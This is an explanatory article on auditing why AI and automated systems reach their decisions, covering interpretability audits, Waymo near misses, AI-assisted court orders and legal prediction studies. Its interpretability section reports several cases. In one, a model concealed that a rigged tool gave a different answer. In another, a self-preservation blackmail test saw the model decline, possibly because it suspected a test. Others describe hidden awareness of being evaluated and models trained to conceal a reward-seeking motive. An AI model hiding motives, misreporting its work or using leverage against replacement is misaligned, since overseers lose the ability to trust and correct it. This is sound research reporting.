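About 5% of the listed neurons were related to ethics. They tended to rank higher by activity in the trolley prompts, where the highest-ranked one was typically third, compared with ninth in the other prompts. But these rankings are sensitive to how the researchers label a single neuron.

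The 5% does not show that ethics played a small part in the model's answers, because a model can reach a moral judgment using neurons that represent injuries, legal duties or numbers. For example, choosing to save five people instead of one requires comparing the two numbers, and a neuron that does this would not count as ethics-related. The study also included no non-moral prompts for comparison, so we can't tell whether 5% is high or low.

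A larger share would not have shown that ethics decided the answers either, because the label describes what a neuron responds to, and Dasdan and colleagues did not change any neurons to see what effect they have. They propose that future audits test whether features carrying morally relevant information cause the model's verdicts, and whether this still holds when incidental wording changes.

### What internal inspection has found in practice

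The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found a clear case of the model reaching a correct answer on an unexpected basis. Researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem to solve with a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this. However, researchers first learned from behavioral testing that the model sometimes ignored its tools.

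Internal inspection also helped researchers find out why early versions of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and it still replied in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. The activation descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka". This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

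A model can also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it, and declined. Its written reasoning in one run did not mention a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that suspicion was why it declined, the result is weak evidence of what it would do in a real situation.

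Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected one. The signs tended to be rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, which suggests that they track suspicion. But this does not establish that suspicion changed the model's decisions. The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model has read, so the researchers advise looking for recurring themes and confirming them by another method.

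Planted motives allow a fairer test because the right answer is known. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed would score highly with its *reward model*, the system that scores answers during training. They also trained it to hide this motive. One of its habits was putting chocolate in recipes. AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder could identify the motive without seeing the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. The auditors with the autoencoder were better at tracing the habits to a common cause, though they did not find significantly more of the individual habits. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

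More thorough behavioral testing can often do as well as looking inside the model, or better. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors and set an AI investigator to find them. In one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 runs with ordinary conversation, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with a tool that tried many varied prompts. Across all the models, the investigator succeeded 58.0% of the time with the best prompting tool, compared with 35.5% with ordinary conversation. No tool that used the models' internals did as well as the best prompting tool.

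Planted behaviors are an imperfect test, however. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training may leave traces that make a model easier to audit than one whose faults arose naturally. The planting can also fail. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only seven of the 13 AuditBench models screened showed their documented behavior in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than an unmodified model.

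## Near misses as evidence of risk

An auditor who plants a behavior in a model knows which fault to look for, but nobody knows this in ordinary use, where the first sign of a fault may be a *near miss*. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but would have if circumstances had differed slightly. Safety engineers distinguish a *loss*, the harm itself, from a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that engineers can redesign a system to remove a hazard, or add controls, before any loss occurs.

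Crash counts leave out near misses, which can follow from a wrong decision, as when a car runs a red light at an empty crossing. They can also follow from a right decision made for a faulty reason, as when the car in the invented example braked for a shadow and so avoided hitting the pedestrian.

### What crash counts can show

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves by their crash record. Their report, *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to clean test pairs, the death-free distance needed to show a rate no higher than this is

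*n* = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed about 12.5 years.

That distance is now within reach. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a filing by the US road-safety regulator, Waymo's software passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that fall. At that pace, it would have reached roughly 250 million by December 2026. But the fleet has grown from about 3,000 cars to 4,488, so the total is probably near or above 275 million.

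Less severe crashes are more common, so researchers can compare them sooner. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 56.7 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than expected from human drivers. That is good evidence about how often the cars hurt people, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular part of the software works for the right reasons.

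The miles also span many versions of the software. One release went into broad use in mid-September 2025, and Waymo began replacing it on November 5. At two million miles a week, it covered about 14 million miles. If it had been as deadly as human drivers, the expected number of deaths would have been 0.15, with an 86% chance of none. Even a death rate 20 times the human one would have been hard to rule out from 14 million miles without a death. Yet this release had a fault that made cars drive past stopped school buses, and harmless incidents exposed the fault within weeks.

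Relying on a system's past record after the system has changed can be dangerous. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX 8. The airliner's version differed in key ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal accidents followed.

Reversals on appeal are a similarly slow signal about legal decisions. Many losing parties never appeal, and others settle before a higher court rules.

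### Time to collision

Engineers can use *time to collision* to measure how close a car came to crashing. It is the gap between two objects divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car traveling at 10 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle 20 meters away has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

To stop within a distance *d* from a speed *v*, a car needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). At 10 m/s with 20 meters to stop, that is 2.5 m/s², which is moderate braking. If the software recognizes the obstacle a second later, only 10 meters remain and the car needs twice the deceleration.

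| Delay before braking | Gap left | Time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 second | 10 m | 1 s | 5 m/s² |
| 1.5 seconds | 5 m | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² |

On a dry road, a car that brakes at once and a car that brakes a second late can both stop in time, and a crash log will record "no collision" for both. Suppose instead that the road is slippery, the tires allow only 4 m/s² of braking, and each car is traveling at 10 m/s when an obstacle appears 20 meters ahead. The car that brakes at once stops with 7.5 meters to spare, while the late one hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h).

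*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software could no longer use her earlier path to predict where she would go. It recognized an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but a function meant to reduce false alarms then delayed any response by one second.

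If the car was traveling at a constant 39 miles per hour, its speed on impact, then when it first detected her it needed to brake at only about 1.6 m/s² to stop before reaching her. With 1.2 seconds left it needed about 7.3 m/s², and when the delay ended it needed about 44 m/s², which is impossible.

Police calculated that Herzberg would have crossed safely if she had walked another 2.1 feet, which takes about half a second. In that case, the software could have made all the same mistakes and the log would have shown no collision. Uber's test cars had already driven that circuit about 50,000 times.

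A short time to collision shows that the margin was thin but not what made it thin. The software may have recognized an obstacle late, or another driver may have cut in without warning. A long time to collision can be luck, since a car that brakes early for a shadow may stop a comfortable distance from a pedestrian it never detected. The measure also misses some dangers. A car following another at the same speed, a few meters behind, has an infinite time to collision because the gap is not closing. The measure also doesn't flag a car that illegally passes a school bus on an empty road, because nothing is in the car's path.

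### How to review a near miss

A review starts from a particular event and works back to the basis of the decision:

1. Decide in advance what triggers a review, such as a time to collision below one second, a traffic citation or a complaint about a false quotation.
2. Reconstruct the event from the records, including what the system detected, what it predicted, which version was running and what any human did.
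3. Replay the case with one circumstance changed, and see whether the outcome becomes harmful.
4. Classify the basis of the decision as sound or faulty, and if it was faulty, say how.
5. Correct the cause, test the correction on new cases, and watch for the same event under the new version.

Triggers miss lucky successes that had a wide margin, so a review should also draw some uneventful cases at random. The replay is a counterfactual test on a real event, but in driving, the recorded road users cannot react to anything the car does differently. If the car brakes earlier in the replay, the driver behind may appear to run into it, though a real driver would have slowed down. A simulator can make the others react, but then the result depends on how well it models them.

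A reviewer of a newer driving system also cannot rely on its written reasons alone, since experiments have found that these reasons do not always determine how the car drives.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached one from a side street. The car stopped, but then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near students who were getting off. A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. Given how many miles the cars were driving, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

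Waymo's monitoring also picked up an event on September 22, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the behavior to two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. A release in August then changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as in the way, and the car moved off to clear the path.

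Each part had a sensible purpose. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen without any single component failing, because the danger may come from how components interact.

The case also suggests that some earlier stops were correct but made for incomplete reasons. The feature for keeping out of the way existed before August but caused no such trouble until the predictions changed. Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritizing that feature over staying stopped for a bus. If the old software had no such safeguard, the cars had stayed stopped partly because the software had not yet classified them as being in the way. Counting illegal passes before August would not have revealed this, but a test that forced the software to classify a waiting car as an obstruction could have.

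An engineer could confirm Waymo's diagnosis by replaying the event with only the feature for keeping out of the way disabled. If the car stays put, that feature was what moved it. Another replay could add a child stepping out from in front of the bus. Waymo reported that no collisions occurred and that the cars' ability to detect and avoid people remained fully functional. But a small change might have made the event harmful. The Austin school district, quoted by Government Technology, described a car that passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

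Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17 and filed a formal recall in December. It linked 12 citations to the fault. The Austin district had documented 19 illegal passes. In an email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

Then another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, reports preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This time the car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without hurting anyone.

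This event would count the same as those in September in a tally of illegal passes, although its immediate cause was different. The car stopped correctly, then acted on a false answer from a human assistant. Changing the priority between two software features could not have prevented that. A fix would have to improve the assistants' answers, or stop the car from relying on a single answer when its own cameras may show otherwise. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published these findings in March.

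In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had fixed the problem in 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

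Both statements can be true, and neither gives a rate. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the two months before the fix and 13 in the ten months after it. Most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 6 to 1.3. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates. The agency also has to find out what caused the later incidents. If any had the original cause, the fix was incomplete. If they all had other causes, the fix may have worked as intended but been too narrow.

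Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo issued two software recalls on November 30, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals. This failure resembles the bus events, though the cause may be different. It shows why a review should test related situations, such as others where a car must stay stopped even though the road ahead looks clear.

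The other recall concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo had already issued a recall over freeway work zones in June, and NHTSA (2026) records that the company restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. Such a restriction reduces the danger during a review. The second recall suggests that the June review either missed a cause or did not fully correct it.

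### Two withdrawn court orders

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Reuters (2025) reported that both judges later acknowledged their staff had used AI to help prepare the orders.

One order came from New Jersey, where shareholders had sued the drug company CorMedix, alleging that it had misled them about its chances of getting a product approved. On June 30, Judge Julien Neals denied the company's request to dismiss the case. According to a law firm's notice on Newsfile, he found that the shareholders had adequately alleged false statements, intent or recklessness, and a resulting loss.

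On July 22 the company's lawyer wrote to Judge Neals about errors in his opinion. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the opinion attributed many quotations to decisions that did not contain them. It also misstated the outcomes of three cases in which judges had granted motions to dismiss. The lawyer did not ask for a different result. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

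On August 19, Neals (2025) issued a 60-page replacement opinion in *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* and again refused to dismiss the case. On intent, he gave little weight to certifications that executives had signed and none to two executives' departures. He considered it neutral that the executives had not sold stock. He still found the allegations strong enough, drawing on former employees' accounts of an audit that had warned against using the company's manufacturer.

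The replacement shows that a judge could properly reach the same result, but not that the June opinion had done so. Neals also already knew which result he had announced, so his second decision was not an independent check. If another judge who had not seen the first opinion read the same papers and also refused to dismiss the case, that would be stronger evidence that the result did not depend on the errors.

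The other order came from Mississippi. Wingate (2025), the judge, explained in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. The court issued an early draft on July 20 without the usual checks and replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. Wingate attributed the mistakes to a failure to confirm certain information, not to "errors in core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment on the merits". He removed the flawed order from public view, but a copy remains attached to a later motion, so a reviewer can still reconstruct what went wrong.

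A count of reversals would include neither case, because no higher court had to overturn anything. In both, the mistake came to light because a party checked the order. Mistakes that favor the party most likely to notice them could easily go unreported.

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff attach printed copies of all the cases cited. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes national guidance, issued on July 31 of that year, which recommends that users verify all AI output. Checking citations catches invented quotations and misreported outcomes, but it does not by itself catch an argument that cites real cases accurately and skips a legal condition. Courts have separate rules on whether a right result can stand when the ground given for it is wrong.

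### Why people mistake luck for skill

Reviewers tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), a set of five studies with undergraduates. In one scenario, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision higher when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the man had died.

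Outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision if the decision-maker may have known something the reviewer does not. But these students understood that they had all the relevant information the physician had, and those the researchers asked said they should not consider the outcome.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley extended this to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Business students, NASA staff and contractors evaluated a fictional manager who had skipped the investigation of a possible design flaw before launching a spacecraft. Each person read one of three endings:

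- The mission went smoothly.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the craft keep transmitting.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in the wrong position, and the craft was lost.

People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and lower after the loss. The manager had made the same decisions in all three versions, and the near miss and the loss differed only in the position of the sun.

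In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen describe another experiment, in which participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm. Participants knew that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About 75% of those who had learned that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the other participants.

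Both groups still put the risk of failure at 40%, but the group that knew of earlier survivals was more willing to accept it. Rational learning from those survivals doesn't explain this result well, because it would have lowered the group's estimate of the risk. If the true risk were 40%, a rover would get through three storms in a row only about 22% of the time, so three survivals would be some evidence that the risk was lower, and it can be rational to draw comfort from that.

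Something similar can happen to organizations. Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors had known about the risk, but a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance" obscured such concerns.

The wording of a report can affect how people respond to a near miss. In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A sentence such as "the car would have hit anyone crossing in front of the bus" therefore belongs in the incident report, if a replay supports it.

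Blind grading can help here too. Human or AI reviewers could judge the basis for a decision from the record up to when it was made, before they learn whether anyone was hurt.

### Do near misses predict harm?

The objection to all this is that near misses may be a poor guide to where harm will occur. For a given kind of event,

expected harms = number of events × chance that one such event causes harm.

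Suppose one fault causes 100 near misses a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in injury, and another causes two, each with a 1 in 50 chance. The expected number of injuries a year is 0.01 for the common fault and 0.04 for the rare one. An operator that tried only to reduce its total number of near misses would work on the common fault, even though the rare one carries more risk.

The school-bus events give the objection some support. In the January incident, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and none crashed. Most illegal passes evidently end without injury, so counting them is a weak way to forecast injuries. Eleven days later, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) recorded one injury and opened a separate investigation. An auditor would have had no reason to expect that particular crash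 from the bus events.

Engineers can learn from a near miss how harm could happen, even if they cannot learn how often. Herzberg's death required both the software's repeated relabeling of a pedestrian and a one-second delay in responding to emergencies. Either fault could have appeared in an earlier run that ended safely, and an engineer who found it could have seen that it was dangerous without knowing the rate of fatal crashes. A near miss is useful in this way because engineers can replay it with realistic changes. If one change leads to an injury, they should correct the fault. If the system copes with every realistic change, the event may be evidence that its safeguards work.

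Near-miss counts are most useful for comparing events of one kind, when the detection method stays the same and the number of opportunities is known. For the buses, this would mean comparing illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus before and after the fix. Without the number of encounters, a successful fix can look like a failure because a larger fleet meets more stopped buses. Putting cameras on more buses would have the same effect, because they would record passes that used to go unnoticed.

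A falling count of near misses can mislead in the opposite direction. Kroll and colleagues describe organizations with a "no bad news" culture, and cite the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Overconfidence in its design led people to ignore or discount earlier incidents. An auditor who finds very few near misses on file should check some of the raw logs to see whether near misses were rare or staff had stopped reporting them.

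## AI advice on legal outcomes and judgments

Staff of the two judges who withdrew flawed orders in 2025 had used AI to help write a decision. Lawyers and litigants may instead want AI to forecast one, for example when deciding whether to settle a claim or take it to court. A *prediction tool* forecasts what a court will decide, and a *drafting tool* writes or recommends the decision. Both may receive the same case and give the same answer, but a basis that is sound for one can be faulty for the other.

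| | Prediction tool | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | What will this court decide? | What should this court decide, and why? |
| **Proper basis** | Anything the user can know before the decision that reliably goes with the result | The facts of the case and the law that applies to them |
| **Reference answer** | What the court decided | The legally correct decision |
| **Example of a faulty basis** | A phrase written after the judge had reached the result | The judge's past habits |

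A good forecast of a judgment can depend on something that isn't a legal reason. If a judge almost never grants a certain kind of request, a lawyer should tell the client. A tool that drafts judgments must not use this pattern, because the judge who signs the draft adopts its reasons, and an applicant does not have to accept "this judge usually refuses" as a reason. Developers confuse forecasting with drafting when they score a drafting tool against past judgments, since repeating the court's mistakes then raises the tool's score.

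### Judgments that give away the result

Researchers usually train prediction tools on published judgments, because courts rarely release the claim forms and other papers that exist before a hearing. But judges write a judgment after they have reached the result, and the wording can reveal it. Researchers call this *leakage*. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) gives an example from France's Court of Cassation, which typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and "alors que" when it overturns the lower court's ruling. One team had predicted the court's rulings with up to 98.6% accuracy, and Zambrano suspects that the team's models were detecting such phrases.

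*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage, meaning hints of the result in a model's input, using decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The dataset contained 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, since one judgment often decides several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. For each claim, the prediction models received only a description of a few words and a short summary of the facts, both of which language models had extracted from the judgment. The language models had been instructed to leave the result out of the summaries, but hints remained. Two legal experts read the 1,128 claims in the test set, and at least one noticed a giveaway in 289.

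The models had to predict whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result, such as an order to supply more evidence. "Loss" included claims the claimant had withdrawn or settled, so a worker who settled for a good sum counted as having lost. A user who took a forecast of "loss" to mean a weak legal case could be badly misled.

Watson and colleagues scored the predictions by *Macro-F1*. For each possible result, *precision* is the share of the model's predictions of that result that were right, and *recall* is the share of the actual cases with that result that the model identified. The F1 score combines the two:

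F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three results, so a rare result counts as much as a common one. Losses made up 48.8% of the claims, so a program that always predicted a loss would be right 48.8% of the time. Its Macro-F1 would be only about 22 out of 100, because it would score zero on the other two results.

The best model was a simple one that learned a weight for each of the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. The researchers asked DeepSeek, a language model, which of these phrases could reveal the result. It picked 200, including "claimant failed to". They then ran three experiments with these phrases.

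| Who or what made the predictions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Two legal experts, given the same text as the models | about 51 |
| DeepSeek, given five solved examples | 54 |
| Phrase model, all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Phrase model trained on the 200 giveaway phrases alone | 56.1 |
| Phrase model trained on everything, with the 200 phrases hidden in the test | 60.9 |
| Phrase model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |

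### What each experiment proves

A model trained on the 200 phrases alone beat the legal experts, so beating experts on this task is poor evidence of legal skill. The experts also had no chance to learn from 32,030 labeled claims, as the model did. Like other tests on partial input, this one shows whether the phrases are sufficient, but not how much a model with all 5,000 phrases depends on them.

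Hiding the giveaway phrases at test time measures how much the trained model relies on them. Its score fell by 1.4 points, so it had made some use of them. Retraining without the phrases tests whether the remaining text holds enough information to predict the result. The retrained model came within 0.7 points of the original, so the remaining text does hold enough. That would be true even if the original model had relied heavily on the phrases.

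Hiding the 200 phrases tested whether the model was only detecting a result already in the text. Its score stayed above 60, well ahead of the experts. If the phrases had been the whole source of its success, the score should have dropped close to that of a program that ignores the text. Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments are usable for this research if someone audits them for leaks.

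A sceptic could still reply that DeepSeek may have missed some leaks. Three-word phrases overlap, so if "claimant failed to" is hidden, "the claimant failed" may remain and give the same hint. A summary without any telltale phrase can also hint at the result, because judges choose which facts to include partly to justify their decision. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights in which predictions got worse when the models had to use documents written before the judgment. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the earlier documents may also lack facts that the court later learned.

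All three experiments depend on the list of 200 phrases, and people did not agree well on what belongs on it. A law professor and a law PhD candidate separately classified 30 phrases as leaks or not, and they agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. The two DeepSeek results are weak. DeepSeek had labeled 20 of the 30 phrases as leaks, so someone who called every phrase a leak would also have agreed with it 67% of the time.

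The list probably includes some innocent phrases too. One published example, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a claim. A worker who sues over a deduction from wages would use those words before any hearing, and if such claims often succeed, the phrase is a proper basis for a forecast. Some of the 56.1 points may therefore come from legitimate information.

The small drops are also uncertain. With 1,128 test claims, an accuracy of about 62% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same claims is more precise, but drops of 0.7 and 1.4 points still give little information about the exact size of the effect.

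### When the judge predicts the result

Leaked phrases are a faulty basis for a forecast because nobody has them before the ruling. But litigants often know who their judge is, and Zambrano tested whether knowing this improves forecasts. The study covers 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors that judges may consider but does not rank them, so judges have wide discretion. A language model extracted facts from each judgment, such as what each parent had requested, any history of abuse and whether a parent lived near the school. Zambrano then trained one model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges.

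The best single-judge model had a Macro-F1 of 92.85, compared with 82.63 for the best general model. But the single-judge model was tested on only 63 rulings, and it got three wrong. When Zambrano changed the balance of the training data, the same type of model got six wrong and scored 86.54. The general model scored 88.59 on the same 63 rulings.

Comparing the two kinds of model on every judge's cases is fairer. The judge's own model did better for all 13 judges with one learning method, and for nine with each of two other methods. Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity measurably affects the result.

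The data split could explain part of this. Many of the cases involve siblings, who each get a separate ruling on facts that are usually similar. Zambrano describes setting aside 20% of each judge's rulings for testing, rather than 20% of the cases. If siblings ended up on both sides of the split, a judge's own model was trained on near copies of some test rulings, while the general model was not. Watson and colleagues avoided this by keeping all claims from one judgment together. The 13 judges also worked in different cities and years, so their models may have learned local practice as well as personal habits.

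Zambrano also removed groups of facts to see which mattered. Without the parents' requests and the child's wishes, one version of the general model scored 0.61, down from 0.79. Without the facts about abuse, neglect and other behavior, it scored 0.80. Relying on the parents' requests is legally sound, because French courts may rule only on what the parties ask for. The result for abuse is harder to interpret, because only 6.9% of the rulings mention abuse by the father and, as the welfare-benefit and tort-law networks showed, a condition that seldom decides a case has little effect on the average score.

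Other evidence suggests that the judge matters. Zambrano describes an experiment in which a model predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) attributes 58.54% of the variability in US asylum decisions to partisanship.

Zambrano also discusses *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (June 2025), in which Claire Barale, Michael Rovatsos and Nehal Bhuta studied asylum decisions. Their models predicted the results well, but mostly from factors that should not matter when applying asylum law. The judge's identity and the hearing date were better predictors than legal grounds such as the claimant's credibility and reasons for fearing persecution.

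The three researchers then selected six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who granted it rarely or never. On these judges' cases, the model's F1 score rose from 89.8 to 93.8. Some rise was to be expected, because choosing judges from the two extremes makes the judge's name more informative. More troubling, minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants were disproportionately likely to face the judges who rarely granted asylum. Results improved by 20% for minors and by 54% for LGBTQIA+ claimants when the other three judges heard their cases. The comparison was not controlled, so the two groups of judges may have heard different kinds of claims.

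### A faulty basis or a faulty court?

Suppose a model forecasts that an asylum claim will fail because the judge refuses almost everyone, and the judge does refuse it. The forecast was right for a good reason. It accurately described a faulty court, which the claimant's lawyer needs to know about. If the model had drafted the refusal for the same reason, its reasoning would have been faulty even if the claimant had no right to asylum, because that right does not depend on who hears the case.

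An auditor can run the same counterfactual test on prediction tools and drafting tools by changing only the judge's name. A prediction tool should change its forecast if the two judges decide such cases differently, but a drafting tool should make the same recommendation for both.

But the judge's name is not always a sound basis for a forecast. If the court has not yet assigned a judge when the user needs the advice, a model that scored well by using the name will do worse in practice, just as a model that relied on leaked phrases does worse without them. The law may also forbid using the name. France prohibits anyone from reusing judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Zambrano therefore replaced the names with code words and kept the real names apart from the results.

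The hearing date is more ambiguous. Asylum decisions may change from one year to the next for a legally relevant reason, such as a war starting in the claimants' home country, or because a government has put pressure on the courts. A model that uses the date cannot distinguish these causes, and neither can an auditor who sees only that the date was influential. Explanations of the model's predictions may not help, since few of the passages extracted from a human-rights model made sense to a lawyer as reasons. The auditor could instead add the conditions in the home country to the model's input and check whether the date still affects its predictions.

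An organization can also start using a prediction tool to draft decisions without changing the software. If a welfare office trains a model to predict the office's own past decisions, the predictions may be accurate and the model's reasons for them sound for that purpose. But once the office uses the model to recommend decisions on new claims, any past habit of refusing people from certain postcodes becomes a reason to refuse new applicants.

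### A drafting test in Poland

A drafting tool has to supply good legal reasons as well as a result. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. All are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

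For the written part, each model had to draft a judgment on one case. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search legal commentary and past rulings. The official examining committee graded the drafts, giving up to 90 points for substance and up to 10 for style. To pass, a candidate needed at least 50 points and no fundamental errors. The researchers also had GPT-4o grade the drafts, and gave it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

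| Model | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's points for legal provisions | GPT-4o's points for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

Karp and colleagues report that the drafts at first looked correct and polished, even to the committee. On closer reading, the committee found provisions that did not exist or did not apply, and arguments that contradicted each other. GPT-4.1's draft looked most like a real ruling, but it included a legal problem that was not in the case.

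Claude's draft is the clearest example of a result that was better than the reasoning behind it. The committee found the draft's resolution formally correct, but in the reasoning Claude misidentified the type of signature in the case, assessed the deadlines wrongly and misread a key article of the procurement law. Someone who checked only the resolution would have missed these errors.

The software around the models could also produce a decision that looked sound but had a faulty basis. Before the legal analysis, it had to check formal requirements, such as whether the appellant had paid the fee. If the case description did not mention a requirement, the software treated it as met. If the description indicated that a requirement was not met, the software wrote that the appellant had been told to correct the problem and had done so in time, unless the description clearly indicated otherwise.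 This may be reasonable for an exam question, but in a real case the software would be skipping a legal requirement and inventing a fact to justify doing so.

None of this would have been visible from GPT-4o's marks. The model gave each draft 28 points for its use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave none, and scored the best and worst drafts only five points apart.

### Grading the result and the reasoning separately

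Separate average scores for results and for arguments cannot show how often a correct legal result comes with an unsound argument. If 80% of a model's results are correct and 70% of its arguments are sound, the share of answers with a correct result and an unsound argument could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in contracts and asked models first whether there was a flaw, then where it was, why it was a flaw and which law it broke. The models often missed subtle flaws and had even more trouble justifying their findings legally.

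Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LegalScope*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5. Their benchmark, published in November 2026, has 861 questions from law exams and 276 tasks based on 56 real Chinese judgments. For each legal issue in a judgment, the model has to argue once that the court was right and once that it was wrong. It therefore can't do well just by guessing what the court decided. Graders give separate scores for three things:

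- whether the cited law bears on the issue
- whether the answer stays within the given facts and instructions
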